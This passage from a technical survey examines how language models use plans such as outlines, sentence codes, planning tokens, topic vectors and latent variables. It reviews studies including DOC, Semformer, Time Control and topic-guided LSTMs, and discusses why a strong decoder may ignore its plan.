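The plans in both benchmarks came from outside the model being tested. In *Hierarchical Text Generation using an Outline*, Drissi, Watkins and Kalita (2018) tried both extracted outlines and model-written ones on Wikipedia articles. They extracted a representative sentence from each part of an article to form its outline, then trained one model to write such an outline from the article's first sentence and another to turn outlines into articles.

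With the extracted outline, perplexity fell from 31.0 to 20.5. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word of a real text, so lower is better. Some of the gain was almost guaranteed, because the outline consisted of sentences from the article that the model had to predict. But human readers rated articles written without an outline the most coherent, at 3.36 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.14 for those written from extracted outlines and 2.54 for those written from the model's own outlines. The study collected only 70 ratings, and the only statistically significant gap was between 3.36 and 2.54. Drissi and colleagues point out that the second model had trained only on good outlines and so had never learned to handle bad ones.

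In *DOC* (Detailed Outline Control), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) tried to make stories follow a model-written outline. GPT-3 expanded a short premise into an outline with three levels of detail, and another model, OPT-175B, wrote a story of about 3,500 words from it. For each passage, the system built a new prompt containing the current outline item, the next item and a summary of earlier events.

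A much smaller model, the controller, also intervened at every token:

adjusted score of a token = story model's score + strength × controller's score

The controller scores a token higher if the passage would still match the outline item with that token added. Yang and colleagues trained it partly on passages that start on topic and then switch to text from elsewhere in the same story, so it would learn to recognize drift. The controller's strength starts at zero for each item and increases until the system detects that the passage has covered the item. Too much strength made the stories narrow and repetitive.

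Human raters compared pairs of passages and marked whether one, both or neither was faithful to the outline item. They marked 65.3% of DOC's passages as faithful, against 37.1% for an earlier system called Re³. These percentages depend on what the raters were comparing, so they are not general rates of compliance. In another test, annotators checked whether each event at the most detailed level of the outline had happened in the story. They found 58.5% of the events in stories written with the controller and 37.8% in stories written without it. Having the outline in its context was not enough to make a model of that generation follow it reliably, so distance from the plan cannot be the only reason texts depart from it.

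Yang and colleagues also let people edit outlines for up to 15 minutes. The participants judged that DOC's passages followed their intentions better in 80.0% of comparisons, and that Re³'s did in 17.3%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much editing an outline changes the story, because nobody generated a second story from the unedited outline and DOC's users could edit a more detailed outline than Re³'s users. The benchmarks and the 2018 study didn't test edits to individual outline items either.

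More recent work has mostly measured whether planning improves the text. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Planning into Single-Turn Long-Form Text Generation*, trained Gemini Pro to write a summary, an outline and key facts before a science news article. They scored the articles by their overlap with human-written ones. A model trained without plans scored 44.1, and the model that planned scored 46.6. But the model trained to plan still scored 45.9 when it wrote the article without writing a plan first, which is about 70% of the gain. The proportion was similar for Wikipedia articles. Most of the benefit seems to come from what the model learned in training, so a better article is weak evidence that its outline improved it. Liang and colleagues did not compare the articles with their plans.

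A good outline may not lead to a good text. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, scored outlines and finished texts separately for seven writing systems and found that the two rankings correlated only moderately. The evidence is thin because the study evaluated only a few samples of finished text and used the same model for writing and judging. The outlines were also derived from existing texts, and neither set of scores measures whether the new text followed its outline.

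The falling chapter scores in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* measure agreement with plans that the model wrote itself. For the chapter plans in the model's training data, the researchers listed events in bullet points, usually of 10 to 20 words, and rated each scene from 0 to 100 for qualities such as action, dialogue and pacing. A chapter could therefore contain all the planned events and still depart from the plan in how it tells them.

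### Coverage, order and specificity

An art gallery is either on floor 11 or it isn't. Fiction is harder to check. Suppose the outline for a chapter has four items:

1. Ana finds a letter that her mentor has hidden.
2. The hero doubts her mentor.
3. He gives her a sealed message to deliver.
4. A storm destroys the bridge.

The second item, about Ana, could produce an argument, a sleepless night or a single glance. The question-based grounding score used for summaries would be little help, because "Does she doubt him?" has no answer phrase to look for. Three separate scores are more informative:

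coverage = items that appear in the chapter / items in the outline

order = pairs of covered items in the planned order / all pairs of covered items

specificity = covered items that a judge can identify from the chapter / covered items

To score specificity, the judge reads the chapter without the outline and tries to pick the real outline item from a list of similar ones, such as "the hero misses her mentor" and "the hero fears for her mentor". With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

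| Chapter (invented) | Coverage | Order | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four events happen in order, but the only sign of doubt is "Ana wondered about him." | 4/4 | 6/6 | 3/4 |
| Ana clearly doubts her mentor before she finds the letter. | 4/4 | 5/6 | 4/4 |
| Ana's doubt is clear and follows the letter, but there is no storm. | 3/4 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

The three scores average 0.92, 0.94 and 0.92 for the three chapters, so a combined score would not show that each chapter went wrong in a different way. In the first, the doubt barely exists. In the second, the letter confirms a suspicion that it was supposed to cause, so the plot has changed even though every event is there. The third needs a new scene. When Yang and colleagues checked detailed events, they measured something close to coverage but were lenient about order, since annotators also accepted an event in the passage before or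 after the right one.

A model acting as judge can miss parts of the outline that the story follows, or give credit for parts it doesn't. If Ana steams open the sealed message before delivering it, most readers will understand that she doubts her mentor, but a judge looking for a statement of doubt may miss it. A judge that has just read the outline may also count any hesitation as doubt, which is why the judge in the specificity test isn't shown the outline. If Ana doubts her mentor in one paragraph and has forgotten this in the next, a judge that checks short passages separately may not notice. The perfect record of LongGenBench's judge is weak evidence that a model can judge such cases, since its questions were of the form "Does this context include 'small art gallery'?"

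Loose items also make edits hard to measure. Suppose an editor changes the second item to "The hero trusts her mentor", but the judge already finds trust in 50 of 100 chapters written from the original outline, because Ana hesitates and then obeys. If all 100 new chapters show trust, the edit response is still only 50 percentage points. An edit that has Ana read the sealed message aloud to a stranger would be easier to measure, because few chapters would include that without the edit.

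## Sentence plans learned as codes and vectors

*Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data* (Cornille, Moens and Mai, 2024) uses numbered groups of sentences as plans. An algorithm forms 1,024 groups from ordinary text, so nobody has to write or label any plans. Before each sentence, a planner predicts which group the sentence will belong to, and the language model writes the sentence with that prediction as a guide. Because an algorithm made the groups, a program can decide which one a sentence belongs to, without the judge needed to decide whether a chapter shows doubt.

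The language models were GPT-2 small, released in 2019 with about 124 million parameters, and OLMo 1B, with about 1.2 billion. Both are tiny by today's standards, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models write, but they still help show how training determines how much a model relies on its plan.

### From sentences to codes

Cornille and colleagues first split Wikipedia articles into sentences. An existing encoder turned each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, with similar sentences getting similar vectors. An algorithm called k-means then sorted the vectors into 1,024 clusters. It picks 1,024 centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The number of the nearest centre is the sentence's code:

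code(sentence) = the cluster whose centre is closest to encoder(sentence)

Cornille and colleagues call these codes "writing actions". The meanings of the clusters aren't specified in advance, but many of the large ones match familiar parts of a Wikipedia article. "He has a bachelor's degree from the University of Florida" belongs to a cluster about education, and other clusters cover birthplaces, careers, film plots and population figures. One of the ten largest covers Italian people and places. The researchers consider this a shortcoming because they wanted the codes to represent a sentence's role in the article, not its topic. The code is also a weak plan, because a model partway through an article about an Italian sculptor will probably mention Italy without it.

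### From codes to text

The planner is a small network separate from the language model. It uses the vectors of the earlier sentences to estimate how likely each of the 1,024 codes is to come next, and the system uses the most probable one. That code is right for 24.7% of sentences, which is far better than chance.

An adapter then feeds the code into the last layers of the language model. At each of these layers it looks up a vector for the code, multiplies it by a learned matrix, and adds the result to the model's own features for every token of the sentence:

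new features = usual features + matrix × code vector

Finally, Cornille and colleagues fine-tuned the language model with the adapter on 285,310 English Wikipedia articles, about 300 million tokens. The model was still trained to predict the next token, but now from the code as well as the text so far, so it could still predict from the text and ignore the code. The planner also uses only the earlier text, so its code is a prediction about the next sentence that the language model might have made without it.

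The planner predicts a code for only one sentence at a time. After the language model writes the sentence, the planner uses the text as written to predict the next code, even if that sentence departed from its code. A text therefore can't drift away from this kind of plan as it can from an outline, and agreement between plan and text can only be judged sentence by sentence.

### What the codes add

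| Code given to the language model | Perplexity, GPT-2 small | Perplexity, OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no fine-tuning | 32.89 | 13.08 |
| The same code every time | 26.69 | 11.81 |
| Predicted code, after training on oracle codes | 26.94 | 11.99 |
| Predicted code, after training on predicted codes | 25.55 | 11.46 |
| Oracle code, after training on oracle codes | 23.92 | 10.99 |

The control model has the same adapter and fine-tuning as the model given predicted codes, but its code never changes and so carries no information. Comparing it with the original GPT-2 shows that most of the improvement came from training on Wikipedia. Predicted codes lowered perplexity by a further 1.14 points for GPT-2 and 0.35 for OLMo, so the content of the code affects the model's predictions.

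Oracle codes lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.77 points compared with the placebo, and predicted codes achieved about 40% of that reduction. No planner could be expected to achieve all of it, because the oracle code is computed from the sentence that the model has to predict. The code therefore reveals part of that sentence, as the extracted outlines for Wikipedia articles did.

Using more clusters makes each code more specific but harder for the planner to predict. The planner can often predict a broad code such as "education", but it would seldom predict one for "studied law abroad" correctly, though a correct prediction would give the language model much more information. Perplexity kept improving up to 8,192 clusters and then got worse.

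### Training on true codes or on guesses

A model trained on predicted codes learns to give them less weight because most of them are wrong, whereas oracle codes are always correct. To check this effect, Cornille and colleagues re-embedded each generated sentence and looked up its cluster. GPT-2's sentences belonged to the planned cluster about 40% of the time after training on oracle codes, compared with about 20% after training on predicted codes. The oracle-trained model followed its plan more closely but had worse perplexity, 26.94 against 25.55, because the codes it relied on at test time were the planner's predictions.

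The 20% match rate is low, but it is close to what this kind of training rewards, because a language model learns to write text with the same statistics as its training data. If the true next sentence matches the planner's code about 25% of the time, a model that had learned this perfectly would also match the code about 25% of the time. After training on oracle codes, a perfect model would match the code 100% of the time, so 40% is well short.

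A perfect language model that never saw the code would also match it about 25% of the time, so 20% agreement is no evidence that the code influenced the text. Only the perplexity results show that it had some influence. The 40% agreement is stronger evidence because it is well above this baseline. However, the comparison is rough because the 25% comes from real articles, and generated text may be easier or harder for the planner to predict. The placebo model's agreement rate would be a better baseline.

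Texts that followed the planner more closely had a more typical structure, but they were not always more like human texts overall. Cornille and colleagues trained a separate model on the code sequences of real articles and measured how well it predicted those of generated texts. GPT-2's score on this measure, called latent perplexity (lower is better), was 353 with the placebo code, 206 after training on predicted codes and 92 after training on oracle codes. The improvement is partly built in, because the planner always proposes the most probable code. On MAUVE, which compares generated texts with human ones as a group (higher is better), OLMo scored 0.56 after training on predicted codes and 0.43 after training on oracle codes, slightly below the placebo's 0.45.

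Cornille, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end Planner Training for Language Modeling*, looked for a compromise by mixing oracle and predicted codes in training. As the share of predicted codes rose from zero to 100%, perplexity improved by about 5% and agreement with the plan fell. Starting with oracle codes and gradually switching to predicted ones gave much the same result as training on predicted codes throughout, perhaps because the model lost its early reliance on the plan.

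### A score that leaves out the plan

One of the scores in these studies is the edit distance between the codes of the generated text and the codes of the human-written continuation of the same article. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of codes into the other. This score does not measure plan following, because the calculation leaves out the codes that the planner gave the model.

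In this invented example, the planner happens to propose the same codes for both texts:

| | Codes | Edits needed to match the human text |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | origin, education, career, family | 0 |
| Planner's codes | origin, career, career, awards | 2 |
| Text A | origin, career, career, awards | 2 |
| Text B | origin, education, career, awards | 1 |

Text A follows every code. Text B ignores the second one but gets the better score, because the planner's second code was wrong. The planner is wrong three times out of four, so such cases should be common.

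The score does measure whether the system as a whole reproduces the structure of human articles, but the differences are small. GPT-2 needed 3.88 edits per 128 tokens with the placebo code, 3.78 after training on predicted codes and 3.69 after training on oracle codes. In *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024) found no clear trend in the score as their planners improved. Their best score, 4.30, came from a stripped-down version with one of the worst perplexities of any planner they tried. They concluded that the score is noisy and recommended that future studies reconsider it.

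### Forcing a code

A direct test of whether the text follows the code would take the choice of code away from the planner:

1. Take the opening of an article and choose a code that the next sentence would seldom have by default.
2. Give the language model that code in place of the planner's and generate the sentence.
3. Encode the sentence and look up its cluster.
4. Generate again from the same opening with a code drawn at random, as a control.

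The edit response is then

p(sentence has code a | opening, forced code a) − p(sentence has code a | opening, random other code)

The random code is the control. It also replaces the planner's choice, so any disruption caused merely by an unexpected code affects both sides of the comparison.

A code for population figures makes no sense in the middle of a film plot, so failing to follow it there isn't much of a fault. The experimenter could report results separately for codes that the planner rated as plausible and implausible. The boundaries between clusters are also somewhat arbitrary, so a sentence about someone's first teaching post might fall under education when the planned code was for career. To see how often this happens, the experimenter could paraphrase real sentences and check how many keep their code.

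Cornille and colleagues did the re-embedding step, but with codes the planner had chosen, so their 40% and 20% measure agreement. They came closer to the full test in another experiment. They tried all 1,024 codes at every sentence of 58 articles and recorded how well the model predicted the real text with each one. The model predicted the text much better with the oracle code than with a random one, which is good evidence that the code has a causal effect on the model's predictions. But on average, 17 other codes gave better predictions than the oracle code.

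Some of those 17 may have scored better by luck, as a few of 1,024 attempts would. To check, the researchers added random noise to the oracle code's vector. About half the noisy versions also beat the original, but the best of them did not do as well as the best alternative codes, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. A code's effect on the language model seems to differ somewhat from the meaning of its cluster. Someone who wants a sentence about education might do better with a code other than the one for education, but the researchers didn't test this, because they only scored existing sentences and did not generate new ones.

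The follow-up papers did not fill the gap in their main experiments. The agreement figures in *End-to-end Planner Training* are again for codes that the planner predicted, and Mai and colleagues used perplexity and edit distance.

### When the plan becomes a forecast

Both successors improved the planner in ways that make it harder to say what following the plan would mean. The original system uses only the planner's most probable code and discards the other probabilities. This hard choice also prevents the planner from learning from the language model's errors, since training can't pass a gradient back through it. Cornille and colleagues replaced the choice with a weighted average in their end-to-end version:

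plan vector = sum over all codes of p(code) × code vector

If the planner gives education a probability of 60%, career 30% and family 10%, the language model receives a blend of the three vectors in those proportions. GPT-2's perplexity fell from 25.55 to 25.23 when the planner and language model trained together for the second half of training. Most of this gain came from the blending, since blending with a fixed planner had already lowered perplexity to 25.32. A blend that gave all codes equal weight scored 26.69, the same as the placebo code. The best version lowered OLMo's perplexity by only 0.09 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

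Joint training could also change what the codes mean. Once the planner is trained to help predict the next token, it can use the code for education before sentences about other topics. To guard against this, one version continued training the planner to predict clusters as well, and its perplexity was almost as good, at 25.24. Planners that had never been trained on clusters did worse, at 25.80 or above.

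Mai and colleagues extended the planner to predict up to ten sentences ahead. They sampled several possible sequences of codes and gave the language model a summary of them all. Planning further ahead improved GPT-2's predictions only when the model received several sequences. Its perplexity was 25.54 with the original one-step planner, 25.32 with ten sequences of ten codes each, and 25.76 with only one sampled sequence.

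No text can follow ten different sequences. These plans predict what the text is likely to say rather than prescribe it as an outline would, and a model that has learned to use such predictions will sometimes go against them. One could still test whether such a plan controls the text by shifting the blend from 60% education to 60% career and measuring how much the share of each kind of sentence changes. However, an editor who wants a sentence about careers would need a model that treats the plan as an instruction, and training on predicted codes makes a model less likely to do that.

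### Planning tokens before steps of reasoning

The planner can also be part of the language model. Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, trained models to solve problems, mostly in maths, by writing special tokens before each step to indicate its type. In one version the types are plus, minus, times and divide. In the others, an algorithm groups the steps by the hidden states they produce, much as Cornille and colleagues grouped sentences.

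Cornille and colleagues compared an internal planner of this kind with their external one. Perplexity was lower with the external planner, by 0.81 points when they fine-tuned the whole model and by 1.22 when they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters. They conclude that it helps to keep the planner outside the language model. But the internal planner had to train on oracle codes, because it was learning to plan and to use plans at the same time, while the external version trained on predicted codes. In the main experiment with GPT-2, training on predicted codes instead of oracle codes lowered perplexity by 1.39 points, so this difference could account for the whole gap.

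Wang and colleagues included a good control, in which the model gets the same tokens before every step. These tokens allow extra computation but carry no information about the step. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the best of the learned groupings in the last column. The averages for Phi-1.5 cover three sets of maths problems, and those for Llama 2 also include a set of general questions.

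| Model | No planning tokens | Same tokens every time | Tokens for learned types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 13.5 | 17.6 | 17.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 35.5 | 37.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.7 | 42.2 | 43.9 |

The placebo produced nearly all the gain for Phi-1.5, the smallest model, but more than half of the gain for the Llama models depended on the types. Wang and colleagues also found that the Llama 7B model attended more to the learned tokens than to ordinary ones, and much less to the placebo tokens. They acknowledge that attention is a debatable measure of importance. It also doesn't show how the tokens affect the step that follows.

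Nobody swapped the tokens to test this. The arithmetic tokens would be ideal for such a test, since a program could replace "plus" with "times" and check which operation the next step uses. A model that responded strongly to the swap would be following its plan, but it would get the problem wrong. The arithmetic tokens are the only ones that a person can read, and they were also the least successful. With Llama 2 13B, they lowered accuracy on all three sets of maths problems compared with no planning tokens.

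### Planning tokens that predict the continuation

*Semformer* gives its planning tokens a different job. Yin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Semformer*, put a few trainable tokens between the prompt and the continuation. During training, a second network compresses the true continuation into a short series of vectors. The language model must predict those vectors from its hidden states at the planning tokens, so its training goal has three parts:

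total loss = error in predicting the next token + error in reconstructing the continuation from its compressed form + weight × error in predicting the compressed form

The second network is not needed after training. The planning tokens are the same for every prompt, and whatever plan the model makes is in the hidden states it computes at those positions. Such a plan is borderline explicit, because it has a fixed place in the sequence but nobody can read it.

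Yin and colleagues tested the design on a puzzle that requires looking ahead. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given target. Ordinary training fails because the model is given the correct earlier points while it learns to predict the later ones. It only has to look up the next point on the path, so it never learns to choose the right path at the start. GPT-2 Large therefore got 49% right with two paths, 20% with five and 10% with ten, about the same as guessing. Adding extra tokens without the prediction task made no difference, but Semformer scored over 99% in all three cases.

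This is strong evidence that training on the compressed continuation teaches the model something that extra computation alone does not. On ordinary text, however, the model hardly needed the planning tokens after training. Yin and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on web text and removed the tokens for testing. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 35.6 with or without them, compared with 37.5 for a standard model. On LAMBADA, a test of long-range prediction, removing them raised perplexity from 38.8 to 39.5, still well below the standard model's 42.5. As with the news articles that Liang and colleagues generated, most of the benefit came from learning to plan and remained when the model was given no plan.

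Ordinary text may need less planning than the puzzle. To test whether the answer depends on the planning tokens, one could run the puzzle twice with the same paths but different targets, then copy the hidden states at the planning tokens from the first run into the second. If the model then wrote out the path to the first run's target, the copied states would have overridden the target named in the second prompt. Yin and colleagues instead inspected attention patterns and found that the planning tokens attended to the correct path and the answer attended to the planning tokens. We would expect this pattern if the answer depends on the planning tokens, but it doesn't prove that it does.

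### A route through sentence space

Time Control, the oldest of these systems, plans a whole document as a series of vectors, one for each sentence. Wang, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modeling via Stochastic Processes*, trained an encoder to place the sentences of a document along a Brownian bridge, a random path with a fixed start and end. If the path runs from z₀ to z_T, the vector at step t follows a normal distribution with

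mean = (1 − t/T) × z₀ + (t/T) × z_T

variance = t(T − t)/T

In a path of ten steps, the vector at step five is on average halfway between the two ends, with a variance of 2.5. The variance at step one is only 0.9, so the vectors vary most in the middle of the path. The encoder learns this arrangement from sets of three sentences from the same document. It is trained to place the middle sentence closer to the expected point than a sentence from another document.

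The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 to write each sentence from its vector and the preceding text. In training, they used oracle plans, meaning vectors taken from the true sentences. To generate a new document, the system draws a start and an end vector, samples a path between them, and moves to the next vector whenever GPT-2 finishes a sentence.

After publication, the team discovered that their code had repeated the first vector for the whole document instead of using the path. A corrected version of the paper compares the two methods, so the original mistake serves as a useful control. One test forced the models to continue dialogues past their natural end and measured how far the length of each speaker's turns differed from the typical length. The three values in each table cell are for vectors of 8, 16 and 32 numbers.

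| Plan | Deviation, restaurant dialogues (%) | Deviation, cinema ticket dialogues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned GPT-2) | 81.7 | 108.5 |
| Sampled path | 41.9 / 21.5 / 33.2 | 69.8 / 60.8 / 53.5 |
| First vector repeated | 15.6 / 13.7 / 8.6 | 36.4 / 37.4 / 30.2 |

In every case, repeating the first vector worked better than following a path. Neither method was consistently better at putting the sections of a document in the right order, the task where a path from start to end should help most. The path therefore doesn't explain why Time Control did better than plain GPT-2 on these dialogues. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with the vectors made GPT-2 better at continuing long texts.

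The sampled path seems to have made GPT-2's restaurant dialogues worse, perhaps because it contained vectors unlike those of any real sentence. Both methods used the same trained model, so if GPT-2 had ignored the vectors, the results should have been about the same. Some variation is due to chance, and the team found that even the type of graphics card affected the results, but the gaps for the restaurant dialogues look too large to be explained this way.

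Section lengths are only indirect evidence of whether a model follows its plan. For vector plans, a re-embedding test would encode each generated sentence and check whether it is closer to its planned vector than to one from another document's plan. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* made this comparison for whole texts. To test whether editing the plan changes the text, one would keep the preceding text fixed, swap in the other document's vector, and check which of the two vectors the new sentence is closer to.

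## Topic vectors and why a plan can be redundant

Predicted sentence codes lowered GPT-2's perplexity slightly, and the larger OLMo's even less. With topic vectors, an older kind of plan, the gain disappears when the language model can infer the topic from the text. *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (Zheng, Vafa and Blei, 2023) re-tested four such systems, published between 2017 and 2020. All four use LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and passes a hidden state from each word to the next.

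### How a topic vector enters the prediction

A topic model uses the words in a document but ignores their order. Each topic gives some words a high probability, such as "storm", "snow" and "inches" in a weather topic. The topic vector is the mix of topics that best accounts for the document's words, for instance 70% weather and 30% transport.

TopicRNN, one of the four systems, adds the topics' preferences to those of the LSTM:

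score of next word = score from hidden state + score from topic vector

It leaves out the second term when it expects a very common word such as "the", since topics have little to do with those. TDLM, which Lau, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Topically Driven Neural Language Model*, introduced, changes the hidden state instead:

new hidden state = (1 − gate) × hidden state + gate × topic-adjusted state

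The gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the hidden state and the topic vector. If they are all 0, the topic vector has no effect on the next word. TDLM therefore learns how much its plan affects each word.

### The re-test

Zheng and colleagues compared each system with an ordinary LSTM of similar size that had seen all the document's previous words. They used Associated Press news (APNEWS), film reviews (IMDB), a mixed British corpus (BNC) and Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2). Each cell gives the perplexity with topics, then without.

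| System | APNEWS | IMDB | BNC | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicRNN | 56.6 / 56.5 | 73.0 / 73.1 | 96.8 / 96.4 | 93.2 / 90.7 |
| VRTM | 56.8 / 56.5 | 73.6 / 73.1 | 96.3 / 96.4 | 90.8 / 90.7 |
| TDLM | 53.7 / 53.5 | 68.8 / 68.8 | 91.4 / 91.2 | 90.4 / 89.9 |
| rGBN-RNN | 52.6 / 51.9 | 64.8 / 66.6 | 97.7 / 88.8 | – |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the plain LSTM always matches or beats the topic-guided systems. The one exception in the table is rGBN-RNN, which beat its baseline by 1.8 points on film reviews. But its language model had 11.6 million parameters to the baseline's 7.9 million, not counting word vectors, and it did much worse on the British corpus.

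The original papers reported clear gains. Lau and colleagues gave a perplexity of 52.75 for TDLM on APNEWS and 64.13 for a plain LSTM. But their LSTM received only the current sentence, while TDLM also received a summary of the rest of the document. Zheng and colleagues ran the same kind of sentence-level LSTM and got a perplexity of 65.0. Giving it the earlier sentences as well reduced this to 56.5, and adding a layer like the one TDLM uses for its gate reduced it to 53.5. These two changes, neither of which involves topics, account for the whole advantage.

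The other flaw was that several evaluations used topic vectors estimated partly from future words. Suppose a news story opens with a council meeting and ends with a shooting at it. A topic vector computed from the whole story gives "crime" some weight from the start, which makes "police" easier to predict when it first appears, so the vector is partly an oracle plan. Lau and colleagues left out only the current sentence when they computed the vector, so it still reflected later ones. This is legitimate for TDLM, which they presented as a model of single sentences, but the result isn't comparable with that of a model given only earlier words. The published evaluation code for VRTM and rGBN-RNN also used future words, although both were presented as models of whole documents.

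In a fair test, the system computes the topic vector from the previous words alone. The vector then contains no information that those words lack, and for the true probabilities

p(next word | previous words, topic vector) = p(next word | previous words)

A topic vector can still help a network that is bad at recognizing topics. The re-test suggests that LSTMs recognized topics well enough to make the vector redundant. There had been reason to hope it would help them, because they struggle to use distant context.

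### Topics in the plain model's hidden state

To find out why the vectors didn't help, Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict TDLM's topic vector from the hidden state of the plain LSTM, which had never been given topics. They took one hidden state for every 30 words. As a control, they trained the same probe on an LSTM with random weights.

| Dataset | Variance of topic vector explained, trained / untrained LSTM (%) | Largest topic identified, trained / untrained LSTM (%) |
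|---|---|---|
| APNEWS | 62 / 13 | 34 / 4 |
| IMDB | 40 / 2 | 18 / 3 |
| BNC | 38 / 7 | 31 / 10 |
| WikiText-2 | 35 / 2 | 51 / 13 |

Finding the largest of 100 topics a third of the time is a good result, and the LSTM had clearly learned something about topics merely from predicting words. But the linear probe didn't recover 38% of the variance on APNEWS, and it missed more on the other datasets. Some of the missing variance may be in the hidden state in a form that a linear probe can't read. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that predicting words doesn't require the exact topic vector, which would explain why the plain model did just as well without it.

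The untrained LSTM is a weak baseline. A trained network might outperform it just by retaining the last few words better, and those words often reveal the topic. Garg proposes comparing probes with what simple inputs predict, which here could mean training a probe on counts of the last 30 words. If that probe also explained about 60% of the variance, there would be little reason to think that the LSTM represented the document's topic more broadly.

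Nobody altered the hidden state to see whether the predictions changed. The evidence that the topic vector is redundant therefore comes from the perplexities, and the probe only makes one explanation of them more likely.

### Why a strong decoder ignores a learned plan

TDLM's topic vector always carries information about the document, because part of the training requires it to predict the document's words. Other systems have to learn what the plan should represent and how to use it at the same time. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder reads the finished text and produces a latent variable z, which serves as the plan, and a decoder writes the text from z. Training can leave z with no information about the text, a failure known as posterior collapse.

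Training maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of the text:

log p(text) ≥ expected log p(text | z) − KL(q(z | text) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution over z, and p(z) is the prior, from which the system draws z when there is no text to encode. The first term on the right measures how well the decoder predicts the text from z. The KL term measures how far q departs from the prior. With logarithms to base 2, it is the penalty in bits for putting information into z. If the encoder returns the prior for every text, the penalty is zero, but z then contains no information about the text.

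Suppose z is one of 32 equally likely topics, so specifying it takes 5 bits, and the topic can always be identified with certainty from the text. A strong decoder that conditions on all the previous words needs 100 bits to encode a certain text about a snowstorm. The probability of the text is the probability of its topic times the probability of the text given that topic, so 5 of the 100 bits specify the topic and 95 specify the rest.

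| Invented case | Bits for z | Bits for text given z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong decoder, z unused | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Strong decoder, z names the topic | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Strong decoder, z names the topic imprecisely | 5 | 96 | 101 |
| Weak decoder, z unused | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Weak decoder, z names the topic | 5 | 110 | 115 |

Without z, the strong decoder needs 5 extra bits to encode the first few weather words, because it gives them low probability. It can then infer the topic from those words. With z, the same 5 bits are used to encode z instead, so the total stays the same. The weak decoder has no access to earlier words, so without z it gives low probability to every mention of snow. For this decoder, 5 bits in z save 20 bits in the text.

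Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, found much the same pattern with LSTMs. In nearly all their ordinary training runs, the KL term fell to zero and the decoder became a plain language model. They tried to prevent this by raising the KL term's weight gradually from zero during training and by hiding some of the previous words from the decoder. On a standard set of test sentences, the loss was 100 for a plain language model and 101 for their best model that used z, with 2 from the KL term and 99 from the text. When neither model could see any previous words, the loss was 135 for the plain model and 125 for the model with z, of which 15 came from the KL term. The figures for the models with z are upper limits, so z may not have made the loss any worse in the first test, and it lowered the loss by at least 10 in the second.

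Bowman and colleagues described the collapse mainly as a training problem. Early on, z is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to do without it, and the encoder then gets almost no signal to improve. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argue that a sufficiently powerful decoder should ignore z even if training works perfectly. They rewrite the total cost as

cost = −log p(text) + KL(q(z | text) ‖ p(z | text))

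The last term penalizes any mismatch between the encoder and the distribution of z implied by the prior and the decoder, as in the third row of the table. It is never negative, and in practice encoders are never exact. A decoder that can model the text without z avoids the penalty by ignoring z, because the encoder then only has to match the prior.

Chen and colleagues turned this into a way of choosing what z should contain. If an image decoder is given only a small window of nearby pixels, it can model the texture itself but has to get the overall shapes from z. The same reasoning explains the early results with topic vectors, since an LSTM given only one sentence needs outside information about the document's topic. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) takes the idea to its limit with a decoder that receives no previous words, so the latent variables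 have to carry the order of the text.

Language models are now much stronger than those LSTMs, and designers usually add a plan to a model that can already write. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, point out that such a model starts training with the best solution in which z does nothing. They also show how the weight on the KL term, β, determines whether information in z is worth having:

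loss = constant + (β − 1) × information z adds about the text + penalties for mismatch and complexity

Putting information in z does not change the loss at the standard weight of 1. It lowers the loss when the weight is below 1 and raises it when the weight is above 1.

### Plans with a fixed meaning

This argument doesn't apply in the same way when the plan encoder is fixed before the language model learns to use it, since the plans can't then become empty merely because the decoder doesn't need them. The sentence codes in Cornille and colleagues' system kept their meanings however little they helped GPT-2, and so did the vectors in Time Control. Extracted outlines and question lists are also fixed in this sense.

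The decoder can still ignore the codes, and a code predicted from the earlier text has the same limit as a topic vector computed from it. Cornille and colleagues argue that their codes differ from topic vectors because they often describe a text's structure rather than its topic. That would help if GPT-2 is worse at anticipating structure than at recognizing topics, which is plausible for a small model but may not hold for a large one.

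### Useless for prediction, useful for control

A plan that doesn't improve prediction may still let someone choose what the model writes. A weather topic doesn't help prediction when the previous paragraph is already about snow, but a user might want to start a new text about the weather. Lau and colleagues tried this by fixing TDLM's topic vector to a single topic. They show three generated sentences for each of four topics, and most fit, including "snowfall totals were one of the busiest in the country" for the weather. One of the three for film, about "james, a four-time star", could equally be about sport. Lau and colleagues take the examples as further evidence that topics drive the language model, but twelve sentences are weak support without a control condition or a count of how often the output fits its topic. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether users could control the text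 through a plan and suggested this for future work.

The models' perplexities can't show whether they rely on their topic vectors, because in ordinary text the topic vector and the previous words agree, and a model can use either to predict equally well. TDLM might depend heavily on its vector even if it could predict as well without it. In posterior collapse, by contrast, the decoder writes the same way for every z, so editing z won't change the text.

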